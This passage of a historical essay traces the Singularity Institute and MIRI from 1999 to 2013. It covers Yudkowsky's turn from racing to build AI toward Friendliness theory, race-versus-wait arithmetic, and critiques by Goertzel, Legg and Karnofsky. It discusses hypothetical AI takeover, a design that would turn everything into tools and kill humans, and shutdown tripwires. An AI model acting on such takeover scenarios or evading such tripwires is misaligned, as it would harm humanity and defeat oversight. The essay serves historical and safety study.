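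The algebra is correct, but it only justifies ignoring the case in which nothing matters. It doesn't show that a machine which discovers the meaning of life will act on it. Yudkowsky later realized he had assumed, without noticing, that a moral truth would compel any mind that understood it. If a machine can know what is right and be indifferent to it, then it can kill everyone even if it knows that doing so is wrong.

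This belief may help explain why, in 1999, he wanted a Singularity as soon as possible even though he thought humanity might well not survive it. If a superintelligence would kill people only when that was the right thing to do, a low chance of survival was no reason to delay.

It also casts doubt on how he came to fear nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalled a debate in 1997 or 1998 in which other enthusiasts claimed that defence against nanoweapons would be easy, perhaps with unbreakable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb. During the argument he noticed for the first time that humanity could die out. He then decided to develop AI at full speed, as he already planned to, so that it would come before nanotechnology.

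So Yudkowsky's main argument for haste in 2000, the race against nanotechnology, was a new reason for something he had already decided to do. That doesn't make it a bad reason, but people tend to check a forecast less carefully when it supports what they already want to do, and the nanotechnology forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

### How benevolence became a design problem

In 2000 Yudkowsky had what he called a tiny discordant thought, that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he could easily answer this with his old argument, since in a meaningless world it would not be right to respect anybody's preferences. But those people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would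 presumably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky believed that people who help out of altruism should get what they think they are getting.

Yudkowsky therefore began to work out how to give an AI a backup morality, in case superintelligences did not find their own. He thought of it as fixing a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory. He later said that his reasons for doing this hardly mattered. The work was important because it made him think, for the first time, about how a programmer would put a morality into a machine, and he got better at this with practice.

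In October 2000, Yudkowsky was still in a hurry and treated Friendliness as a precaution. In a message that month, he mentioned an unpublished section on Friendly AI and a discussion with Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, who seemed to expect an AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

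The backup morality grew into *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2001. The following month he explained on a mailing list why the institute would not develop its AI as open-source software. He wrote that open source works best when programmers already understand what they are making, that an open-source project is hard to start without a running program that does something interesting, and that an AI would need a closely knit team. All three reasons concern how to get the program written, not the possible danger of publishing a powerful AI.

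In May 2002 Yudkowsky was confident that the hardware would soon be ready. He thought computer chips should be more than powerful enough by 2012 if they kept improving at their usual rate, and he would be really surprised if anyone needed more computing power than chipmakers could reach by 2030.

Yudkowsky later criticized himself harshly for repairing his strategy in this period whenever somebody challenged it, and for finding new justifications for the same plan. He recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure", reasoning that if nobody knew whether one design would be benevolent, it was better to pick another that would. He was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into something as pointless as paperclips.

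That description is a little unfair to *Creating Friendly AI*. When Yudkowsky wrote it, he already believed that a single bad AI could end the world, and he had built his whole theory around an AI's highest goal. By 2008 his explanation was that he had accepted the danger in words without feeling it. He compared himself to teenagers who know that car accidents kill people but don't wear seat belts. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had thought of the future as indestructible.

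### What his old design would have done

Yudkowsky's paper on levels of organization was about how human intelligence works, although he thought he was writing about AI. When a draft came out, Emil Gilliam asked whether his AI was too much like a human being. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" might be possible but would be too hard to build because people wouldn't understand it. He later called this an excuse, since people who really understand flight can build a flying machine without feathers.

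He gave up the human model while writing a science-fiction story, which he never finished. Its plot involved a physical effect that produced a chosen outcome by forcing earlier events to be whatever would lead to it. The effect did not think or evolve. He had previously seen human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. Now he had a third example, and he looked for what all three had in common.

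He answered that each is an "optimization process", something that steers the future into a small part of what is possible. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to their results and a "utility function", a rule that scores those results. The AI picks the actions whose results score highest. With a different rule, the same machinery will steer towards a different future just as efficiently, whether the rule is good or bad.

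This refuted his 1997 argument. He had imagined an agent that wanted things. It is easy to imagine such an agent thinking about its goals and choosing better ones, but much harder to imagine how a scoring rule would produce a low score for itself because it was immoral.

Yudkowsky then asked what his old design would have done, as far as it was clear enough to do anything. He decided that it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This would have killed human beings and achieved nothing. He didn't explain in the post why the design would have done this, but presumably a machine that has to prepare for a purpose it has not yet discovered will just go on preparing.

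Yudkowsky thought it would have been too flattering to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world. Having no program to run did not comfort him either, because he had intended to write one.

Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop and admit that he didn't know how to do this yet. He found this very difficult, partly because AI researchers and the public both respected people who were writing code, or who said they would start as soon as somebody funded them. Goertzel objected in the comments on the post that plenty of academics did theoretical AI research, so there was nothing odd about thinking before programming. Yudkowsky replied that those theorists no longer expected to build a general intelligence.

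Yudkowsky gave up less by stopping than he might have, because the Atkinses had to end their financial support in November 2002 and the institute could not have paid for a team of programmers anyway. But his decision was about what he would do if he ever had the means. He doesn't mention money in the post, and nothing suggests that it changed his mind.

### The best project can still fail

Yudkowsky had himself made the usual argument for racing, that if a careful project delays its work to improve safety, a careless one will finish first. He came to think that comparing projects with one another misses the main danger. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve," because an AI has to be good enough to leave people alive, and being better than the alternatives may not be enough.

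Suppose our design has a 90% chance of being safe and our rival's has a 10% chance. If we race and win, humanity's chance of survival is 80 percentage points higher than if the rival wins. If the chances are instead 2% and 1%, our design is still twice as likely to be safe, but winning adds only one percentage point, and racing uses up time in which research might have improved both designs.

Suppose also that we are sure to finish first if we race. If we wait, research raises our chance of being safe from *a* to *c*, but we finish first only with probability *w*. The rival's chance of being safe stays at *b*. Waiting is better when

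*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *b* > *a*

which is the same as

*w* > (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

| | Good designs | Bad designs |
|---|---|---|
| Our design is safe now (*a*) | 90% | 2% |
| The rival's design is safe (*b*) | 10% | 1% |
| Gain if we win instead of the rival | 80 points | 1 point |
| Our design is safe after more research (*c*) | 99% | 50% |
| Chance of still finishing first that makes waiting worthwhile (*w*) | about 90% | about 2% |

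If our designs are bad, we should wait even if we will almost certainly lose the race, whereas good designs justify waiting only if we are nearly certain to stay ahead. Even if research raised our design's chance of success only from 2% to 10%, a chance of about 11% of still finishing first would be enough to justify waiting. And if we published our results and they raised the rival design's chance from 1% to anything above 2%, waiting would be better even if we had no chance of winning.

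The numbers also show that the argument works only if present designs are very unlikely to be safe and more research would help. Yudkowsky had a reason for believing each, but neither reason is conclusive.

He thought the chances were low because very few of the possible designs for a mind would do what people want. Vladimir Nesov, defending him in the comments, compared the problem to guessing a secret key of 150 bits, each a 0 or a 1. If you know the first 100 bits, your chance of guessing the rest is about one in a quadrillion. Knowing ten more bits makes success about a thousand times as likely, but the chance is still only about one in a trillion. If safety is like this, a last-minute effort to make an AI safer achieves practically nothing.

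The comparison illustrates a problem with no partial credit, but does not establish that AI safety is one. Tim Tyler, another commenter, expected a range of better and worse outcomes, and warned that a pass-or-fail attitude could cause serious problems if reality doesn't work that way. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel complained that he had found no clear argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably lead to disaster. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and had to piece the argument together himself.

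Yudkowsky believed that research was the only way forward, but he did not promise that it would work. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), he asked what a twelfth-century peasant could do to avoid dying, and answered that there was nothing. He thought that a whole planet could also face a problem it was unable to solve. If nobody can improve on 2%, waiting gains nothing, and racing for the extra percentage point is the best choice left.

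### How sure is sure enough?

Yudkowsky drew a stricter rule from his mistake than the odds justify. He decided that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He was thinking of someone about to step on a possible landmine. That person can stay safe by standing still, far enough from anyone else, but in a race to build superintelligence, a stranger's mistake kills everyone. If a careless rival were a week from finishing an AI with a 1% chance of being safe, launching one with a 50% chance would be much better than refusing.

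Nesov accepted this. He wrote that a plan known to have a 1% chance of success would be worth using if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain. But he thought such a situation would be very strange, because anyone who understood a design well enough to know it had a 1% chance could probably improve it to nearly 99%. He expected that most people who claimed a small chance of success were guessing.

In Yudkowsky's earlier method for choosing between futures, an estimate within a factor of ten was good enough, but he now believed that people who don't understand how a design could fail can't tell how likely it is to fail. When he warned other researchers, they replied that he couldn't be sure they would fail. He compared this to asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

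When a reader asked if Yudkowsky was demanding certainty, he said no. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant in the design, and a mathematical proof that the AI had this property when it started, assuming the computer chips worked. He also wanted a theory of what the AI would have to prove before it changed itself. He added that no lower standard would make people actually think about the problem.

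This is a sensible standard for research, because a person who has to write a proof will discover what they don't understand. It is a worse rule for deciding when to launch, because it ignores what happens while the proof is unfinished. A proof about the design would also be only as good as its starting definition of Friendliness.

### Shane Legg's objection

In the comments, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, called Yudkowsky's strategy risky. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI. He therefore thought a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to build the AI first, and unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

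Nesov replied that getting anywhere faster was pointless unless the destination was good. Beating a rival matters only if your own AI would do better. Yudkowsky added that no one could attach safety to a finished AI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He said he had already found several basic problems that would be fatal, and that others wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He advised researchers to forget about their rivals and the time, or they would never see how hard the problem was.

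This is a good reply to someone who wants to win with an unsafe AI, but Legg wanted the first powerful AI to be as safe as possible, whoever built it. In a later comment he said that most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of them was going to start such a machine, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

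Whether Legg was right depends on how safety improves with effort. If a modest amount of work can raise a careless project's chance of being safe from 10% to 30%, a small group can achieve a great deal by persuading the leading project to do that work, without building anything itself. If safety is like Nesov's key, the same work achieves nothing. Nesov allowed one exception, in which the leading project agreed to stop and let a safety team solve the problem properly, because it would then in effect become a Friendly AI project.

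Legg was right that the institute would not be first. His warning about theory without a design has also held up well, since a theory of how to write a good goal system is hard to apply to today's trained networks. But he had no answer to the possibility that a small improvement in safety would not change the outcome.

A commenter called Yvain asked how much research was enough. If an AI that Yudkowsky wrote immediately would already be safer than a careless rival's, Yvain argued, he should keep researching only for as long as he could still finish first. Yvain supposed that Yudkowsky must have a very low opinion of his competitors if he planned to continue for years.

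Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He argued that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligence would long remain foolish enough to build an unsafe one. He thought he had been about as clever as a reckless person could be, and he had soon stopped being reckless. Anyone much more capable would stop too, and anyone less capable would waste years on bad methods. He called this the last thread on which humanity's doom hung, and admitted that he was generalising from one case.

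It was not much to rely on. Another commenter pointed out that intelligent people may have different values and accept more risk to others, or may work for institutions that press them to go ahead. Legg's career was an early warning, because he understood that the first powerful AI might kill everyone and still went on to help found a company that builds AI.

### What survived the change

Yudkowsky gave up only one of the four premises behind the institute's original plan, that a small group could build a good superintelligence in time. He still believed that someone would build a superintelligence, that nobody could prevent it, and that the first one would determine what happened to everyone else.

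In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted in the comments, Yudkowsky considered another route, making people more intelligent. He would have liked research organisations to work on this, and offered his own ideas to anyone who could find at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. But he thought that humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support such projects, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers were still improving whether or not he was ready. The reader could not tell whether he wrote this before or after his change of mind.

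Yudkowsky also continued to dislike regulation. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a critic of the institute's theory, argued on its mailing list that it had ignored the importance of politics in making AI safe. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, and said that no supporter of regulation had ever done so. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely an unsafe AI was without regulation. Three days after the challenge, Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

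Yudkowsky had just reached the same conclusion about himself, which weakened his earlier case against regulators. In 2001 he had objected that a committee would overrule the cleverest researchers. But if even those researchers were going to kill everyone, overruling them would do little harm, and a clumsy rule that slowed everyone down might allow time to develop a theory of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion. Five years later he still thought that his youthful hostility to regulation had not been far wrong, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000. He responded to not being ready by studying the problem. In May 2004 the Singularity Institute used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to ask major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of it for a subsistence salary so that he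 could continue his research on the theory of Friendly AI.

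## From building AI to research and outreach, 2003 to 2013

The Singularity Institute continued to list creating an AI as its official purpose for four years after Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to build one. American charities state their purpose every year on a tax form. Timelines reproduces the institute's wording, which changed three times.

| Tax years | Stated purpose | Place of building in it |
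|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The whole purpose |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", support research and foster a research community | Comes first, with research beside it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's odds of surviving new technologies | Gives way to theory |
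| 2013 onwards | Do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", implement a smarter-than-human intelligence | A last resort |

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, means an AI that can deal with any subject, as people can, instead of a single task.

The mission to build AI clearly faded, but the institute's tax forms kept describing it for years afterward. The 2013 wording has lasted longest. It includes advising "researchers, leasers and laypeople", where "leasers" is presumably a misprint for "leaders". Both the misprint and the clause about implementing a superintelligence are still in MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024. By then MIRI wanted AI development to stop, and the same form describes its work as research on AI governance and public outreach. Somebody had evidently been copying the old sentence without reconsidering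 it, so how the institute spent its time and money is better evidence of what it meant to do than the wording on its forms.

### Still hoping to build

When Yudkowsky appealed for programmers in April 2003, he also said the institute needed an executive director. He hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality, which he thought would attract the kind of programmers he wanted. By his own later account, he had spent years defending a lethal plan with clever arguments, so it made sense to look for programmers who could also catch such mistakes.

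A team would also have to know what its AI was for. Yudkowsky's answer was "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which he wrote in 2004 and at first called "Collective Volition". It starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Suppose you want a diamond and ask for box A because you think the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this will hand you box B.

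Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do the same for humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these improved wishes where they agreed and mostly hold back where they conflicted.

This specified a machine that one group would build and that would then act for everybody, so it still followed the build-first plan of 2000. But it gave the builders much less say over the AI's values. The AI would learn what was good from the whole human race, rather than mainly from its programmers as in *Creating Friendly AI*, so people who disliked Yudkowsky's values would have less reason to fear his AI.

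The proposal included no method for doing any of this. An AI could not work out the improved wishes of billions of people until it could model their minds accurately, so it would have to be extremely capable before it knew what its goal required. These wishes might also have very little in common. Goertzel later called the idea incredibly infeasible, though great science fiction. He had proposed an alternative, "Coherent Aggregated Volition", but admitted that his own proposals were neither guaranteed to work nor neatly formalised.

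### Conferences and a blog

The institute found its executive director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations. The institute, Thiel and Kurzweil then started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that first met at Stanford University in May 2006.

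The second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, drew about 600 people, according to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. In the news release, Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, promised 17 speakers on the benefits and dangers of advanced AI. Tickets cost $50. Brandon Reinhart's study of the tax returns, *SIAI*, puts the total cost of that Summit at $101,577 and reports that the conference first made a surplus in 2010. (Reinhart also thought that admission was free until 2008, which the 2007 announcement contradicts.)

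In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute called the Summits a growing source of funding. It also said that some of the speakers, including David Chalmers and Steve Omohundro, had gone on to do important work on its subject.

But the conference was an odd way to make AI safer. Goertzel praised the institute for inviting speakers who disagreed with it. This was fair-minded, but it meant that much of the audience heard why a Singularity would be wonderful. The institute feared careless AI projects, yet its yearly event made AI more exciting. Yudkowsky's old policy of selective support required people to speed up the safe version of a technology, which a general rise in enthusiasm does not do.

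The book on rationality turned into a blog. In November 2006 Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning, morality and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to start the community blog LessWrong, and that April he finished the main series, known as the Sequences. The institute described LessWrong as a key place for recruitment, and many of the students who joined its new Visiting Fellows Program in 2009 had first heard of the institute there.

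In 2010 Yudkowsky also began a long Harry Potter story about a scientifically minded Harry. MIRI later asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute, and four named the story.

These efforts attracted clever people, but they did not become a programming team. Reinhart's list of what the institute's fellows produced in 2009 contains only papers and talks, on subjects such as arms control, machine ethics and how to forecast AI. Yudkowsky had also turned to writing about human reasoning in the last years before his 2010 deadline, which he probably would not have done if he still believed in that deadline.

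### The OpenCog grant

The institute did once pay for AI development after Yudkowsky changed his mind. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. The next year, it and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. Novamente also contributed software it had developed since 2001. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported 11 interns on the project in 2008.

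OpenCog conflicted with two of Yudkowsky's views. He had argued in 2001 that the institute's AI should not be open source, and by 2008 he thought that nobody should try to build AI without a theory of how to make it safe. The institute was helping OpenCog get started in the same year that he published his account of why he had stopped trying to build AI himself.

In Goertzel's account, he held the title of research director but directed only the institute's OpenCog research. Other people ran the rest, and they occasionally talked about working in a more unified way but never did. He considered this normal for a small start-up organisation. Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over as president, after which the institute lost interest in OpenCog. Goertzel gave up his title in 2010 but stayed on as an adviser.

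In its own history, MIRI says it turned to alignment between 2000 and 2003, and it does not mention OpenCog. Those dates are right for Yudkowsky, but the organisation did not complete the turn until it dropped OpenCog. The tax forms fit this later date. Developing an AGI appears as a purpose in 2007, the year Goertzel was appointed, and is replaced by theory in 2010.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

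In October 2010, readers influenced by the institute left many comments on Goertzel's blog hoping that OpenCog would fail, because they thought building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much like killing everyone. He answered with a post on the institute's "Scary Idea", which he defined as the belief that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that an AGI might wipe out humanity but disputed that this was "highly likely".

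The argument he pieced together from people around the institute had four steps:

1. A mind picked at random from all the possible ones would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
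4. Unless the AI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the point about random minds plausible. He doubted that values are fragile, since human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress towards that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong opinion about how a takeoff would turn out without a proof, and wanted to learn more from experiments.

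These doubts are enough to reject "highly likely", but they still leave a large risk. If a hard takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and would go badly half the time, the chance of disaster by this route is 15%. That is far too low for the institute to say that builders would almost certainly kill everyone, but even a much smaller chance would justify a great deal of caution.

Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was possible. A proof about an AI in the real world would rest on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to turn the everyday notion of friendliness into an exact mathematical goal. And he suspected any AI that reached high intelligence on an affordable computer would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power.

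He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs instead, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to study how they behaved. They could use the results to develop a theory of AI ethics, and humanity could then decide what to do next, which might include pausing. But the institute's supporters thought that even an early system might undergo a hard takeoff, which would leave humanity no chance to decide. Even if progress is slow, experiments on weak systems cannot show what an AI would do if it were able to overpower its makers.

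Goertzel thought that AGI was "near-inevitable" and that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, so he wanted to build it carefully and in the open. Yudkowsky had used the same premise in 2000 to argue for building it as fast as possible, and in 2010 the institute used it to argue for finding a theory of safety first. They reached different conclusions from this premise because they disagreed about how dangerous a first attempt would be and whether they would learn more from practice or from theory.

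In January 2012 the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, continued the conversation in a published exchange with Goertzel, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He opened with points they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

### Karnofsky on whether such a group should build AI

Holden Karnofsky was a co-executive director of GiveWell, which looks for the charities where donations do the most good. Readers kept asking what he thought of the Singularity Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that the community interested him partly because so many of its members thought critically about how to do as much good as possible.

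He interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 (Open Philanthropy, 2011). He agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that creating a Friendly one first would be enormously valuable, but his intuition was that the institute's work would not help achieve this. Many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, such as by speaking at a Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

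That May Karnofsky began a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who supported the institute. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn suggested that researchers could develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky was not convinced that anybody could usefully design them so far in advance. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

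In May 2012 Karnofsky published his full criticism on LessWrong as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was among those who commented on a draft.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. Even so, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90%. The programmers might have translated their values into mathematics incorrectly, or translated them correctly without noticing that the values would have terrible results. The goals might also be fine but the AI's model of the world wrong. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be fatal. Complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the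 way, and this plan allowed only one attempt.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. The figure alone does not show that the institute should not build an AI, since a careless project's AI might be even more dangerous. His case therefore needed a safer alternative to both, which he thought he had.

He proposed that people should build tools instead of agents. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation and displays the result. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows you the best one, but has no desire for you to take it and no reason to trick you. Nearly all existing software could work like this. A very intelligent tool would be extremely useful and might help people solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.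 He complained that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility.

Commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* found several weaknesses in its argument. One accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer, but argued that getting the mathematics right was not much easier for a program called a tool than for one called an agent. Another pointed out that driving directions are simple enough to check. But if people followed a superintelligent tool's huge and complicated plan without understanding it, they could end up carrying out a takeover themselves.

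The most practical objection came from a systems administrator, who automated his own work by first writing a program that answered a question. Once it answered reliably, he let it act on the answer, so that it would need as little of his attention as possible. AI companies later similarly turned chatbots into agents because customers wanted the work done for them. Karnofsky was right that a useful tool was possible, but wrong to expect that people would be content with one.

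Karnofsky had partly foreseen this. He wrote that a programmer who turned a powerful AI into an agent to gain power would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness. He suggested security measures to stop people from launching such systems. A commenter repeated Yudkowsky's old argument against such measures, imagining a student in 2080 who could buy enough computing power for $200. But Karnofsky's point also counts against the institute's new approach, because if the most dangerous builders would ignore a theory of Friendliness, discovering one would not protect anybody from them.

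Karnofsky's last technical objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. Specialised AIs were overtaking people in one field after another, and they might change the world so much before anyone built an AGI that theories written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

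### Was the institute competent?

Karnofsky then asked whether the Institute was an organisation to bet on. He saw no qualifications or achievements suggesting that its staff were suited to coordinating the construction of a Friendly AI. They claimed unusual insight into rationality, but he thought the best evidence of that would be outstanding success at something, and he had not found any. He enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with most of them, but he did not think they proved that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that the writer could play.

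He wanted the institute to test itself, for example by producing harmless but commercially useful inventions, or by persuading more impressive people to endorse its views. Its best-known supporters did not strengthen its case, because Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions.

The institute's recent history supported these doubts. In November 2009 its staff discovered that two people had stolen $118,803 from it, more than the 2007 Summit had cost. Managing money and designing an AI take different skills, but the institute was asking donors to trust it with a project in which one unnoticed mistake could kill everyone.

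After reading a draft, Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, with no management experience. To solve a problem, he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had already solved it, and did as they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

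Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had known he couldn't run the organisation. He had hoped that others would run it while he worked on Friendly AI and wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either. Donations kept the institute going until it found Muehlhauser. His candid explanation strengthened Karnofsky's case, because the institute had lacked anyone who could manage a small charity during the more than ten years it spent preparing for the most difficult engineering project in history.

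Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too. GiveWell did not recommend the institute, and Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to save their money for a better organisation in the future.

### The 2013 reorganisation

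The institute had already begun to narrow its work. In its 2011 strategic plan, it considered moving its rationality training to a separate organisation so it could concentrate on Friendly AI research. The training became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012. On 6 December that year, Singularity University, an unrelated organisation that Kurzweil had founded, announced that it had acquired the Summit.

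The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. It may have had other reasons, but the old name was confusing. In 2010, Goertzel had felt obliged to explain that the Singularity Institute and Singularity University were different organizations. By August 2013, Singularity University was running the website at the institute's former address, singularity.org.

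Muehlhauser explained the new direction in April in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013). The organisation had been doing research, rationality training and the Summit, and would now do only research. It would put less effort into public outreach because more outreach might not achieve much, and because research centres at Oxford and Cambridge were taking it up with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

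The research would change too. MIRI had been writing introductions to its ideas and studying strategy, which meant asking how AI would develop and what anyone could do about it. It would now give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser gave three reasons:

- Very few people could do good strategic research, so it was hard to buy.
- Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, which gave MIRI an advantage there.
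- Mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they shared MIRI's fears. Within hours of the institute posting a draft of one result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on it.

That result came from a four-person workshop in November 2012 on how an AI could trust an improved version of itself, the central difficulty for a seed AI that is supposed to stay Friendly. The obvious method is for the AI to accept a new version only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. But the new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to be confident that whatever the new one proves is true.

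The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So an AI that relies on such proofs cannot establish that its own kind of reasoning is always trustworthy. It could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic would be weaker than the last.

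The workshop's idea, which came from Paul Christiano, was to give statements probabilities instead of calling them true or false. Such a system can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. This avoided a related limit on what a logical system can express about truth. It was still unclear whether the idea would also solve the problem of trusting a successor when a second workshop, with 12 participants, met in April.

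Small workshops suited MIRI's budget. Muehlhauser expected each to cost about $5,000, so the money the institute had spent on the 2007 Summit would have paid for about twenty. He did not commit to hiring researchers until he knew more about how to produce good mathematics cheaply.

In the newsletter that followed the relaunch party on 11 April, Muehlhauser (2013) told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that becoming a mathematical research institute had been the goal "for roughly a decade". That fairly describes what Yudkowsky had wanted since he changed his mind, but it leaves out OpenCog and the tax form for 2007 to 2009.

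### Why the institute stopped trying to build

Lack of money explains a good deal about 2003, when the institute could barely pay one person. It explains less about each later year, because the institute became less interested in building an AI as it became more able to pay programmers. In 2007 Thiel and two other donors together gave $323,000. According to Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, which reproduces figures from the tax forms, annual revenue rose from about $915,000 in 2010 to $1.6 million in 2012.

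The institute was still much too poor to compete with a large company, and Reinhart found that in 2009 it had less than a year's spending in reserve. Dropping its other activities improved its finances. Its expenses fell from $1.3 million in 2012 to $0.7 million in 2013, and its net assets more than doubled. But it used its stronger finances to pay for mathematics. If money had been the main obstacle, it would have moved back towards programming as its income grew.

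Yudkowsky's search for exceptional programmers never produced a team, though it is unclear whether he failed to find them or stopped looking. By 2013 the institute was instead short of people who could work on the theory. Reinhart had expected it to struggle to pay the salaries of top programmers and academics, and most of its staff in 2012 reportedly earned between $42,000 and $48,000 a year, in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

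Credibility had more influence on MIRI's choice of research. Professional mathematicians would read a proof from an unknown institute, but they could more easily ignore an essay about the end of the world. This was a sensible reason to prefer mathematics to strategy or philosophy, but it also created a risk that MIRI would pick problems because they were respectable and clearly stated rather than because solving them would make a real AI safe.

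The unsolved problem of Friendliness best explains the whole sequence. It explains why the institute spent its growing income on writing, fellowships and workshops, and why it stopped supporting the one AI project it had funded. Goertzel gave the same explanation. He wrote that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI, and that this was why the institute's researchers did not. The change of leadership in 2009 may have determined when OpenCog lost the institute's support, but a new president who thought AGI was safe to build would have had little reason to withdraw it.

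The institute still believed that somebody would build a superintelligence, but it had changed its mind about who was likely to do it. Muehlhauser did not expect MIRI to build most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted the theory to be as advanced as possible when AGI came close, for whoever could use it then. He still saw some chance that MIRI would have to build one, if AGI came surprisingly soon and nobody larger and better funded was taking the problem seriously.

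## From alignment research to calling for a halt, 2013 to 2026

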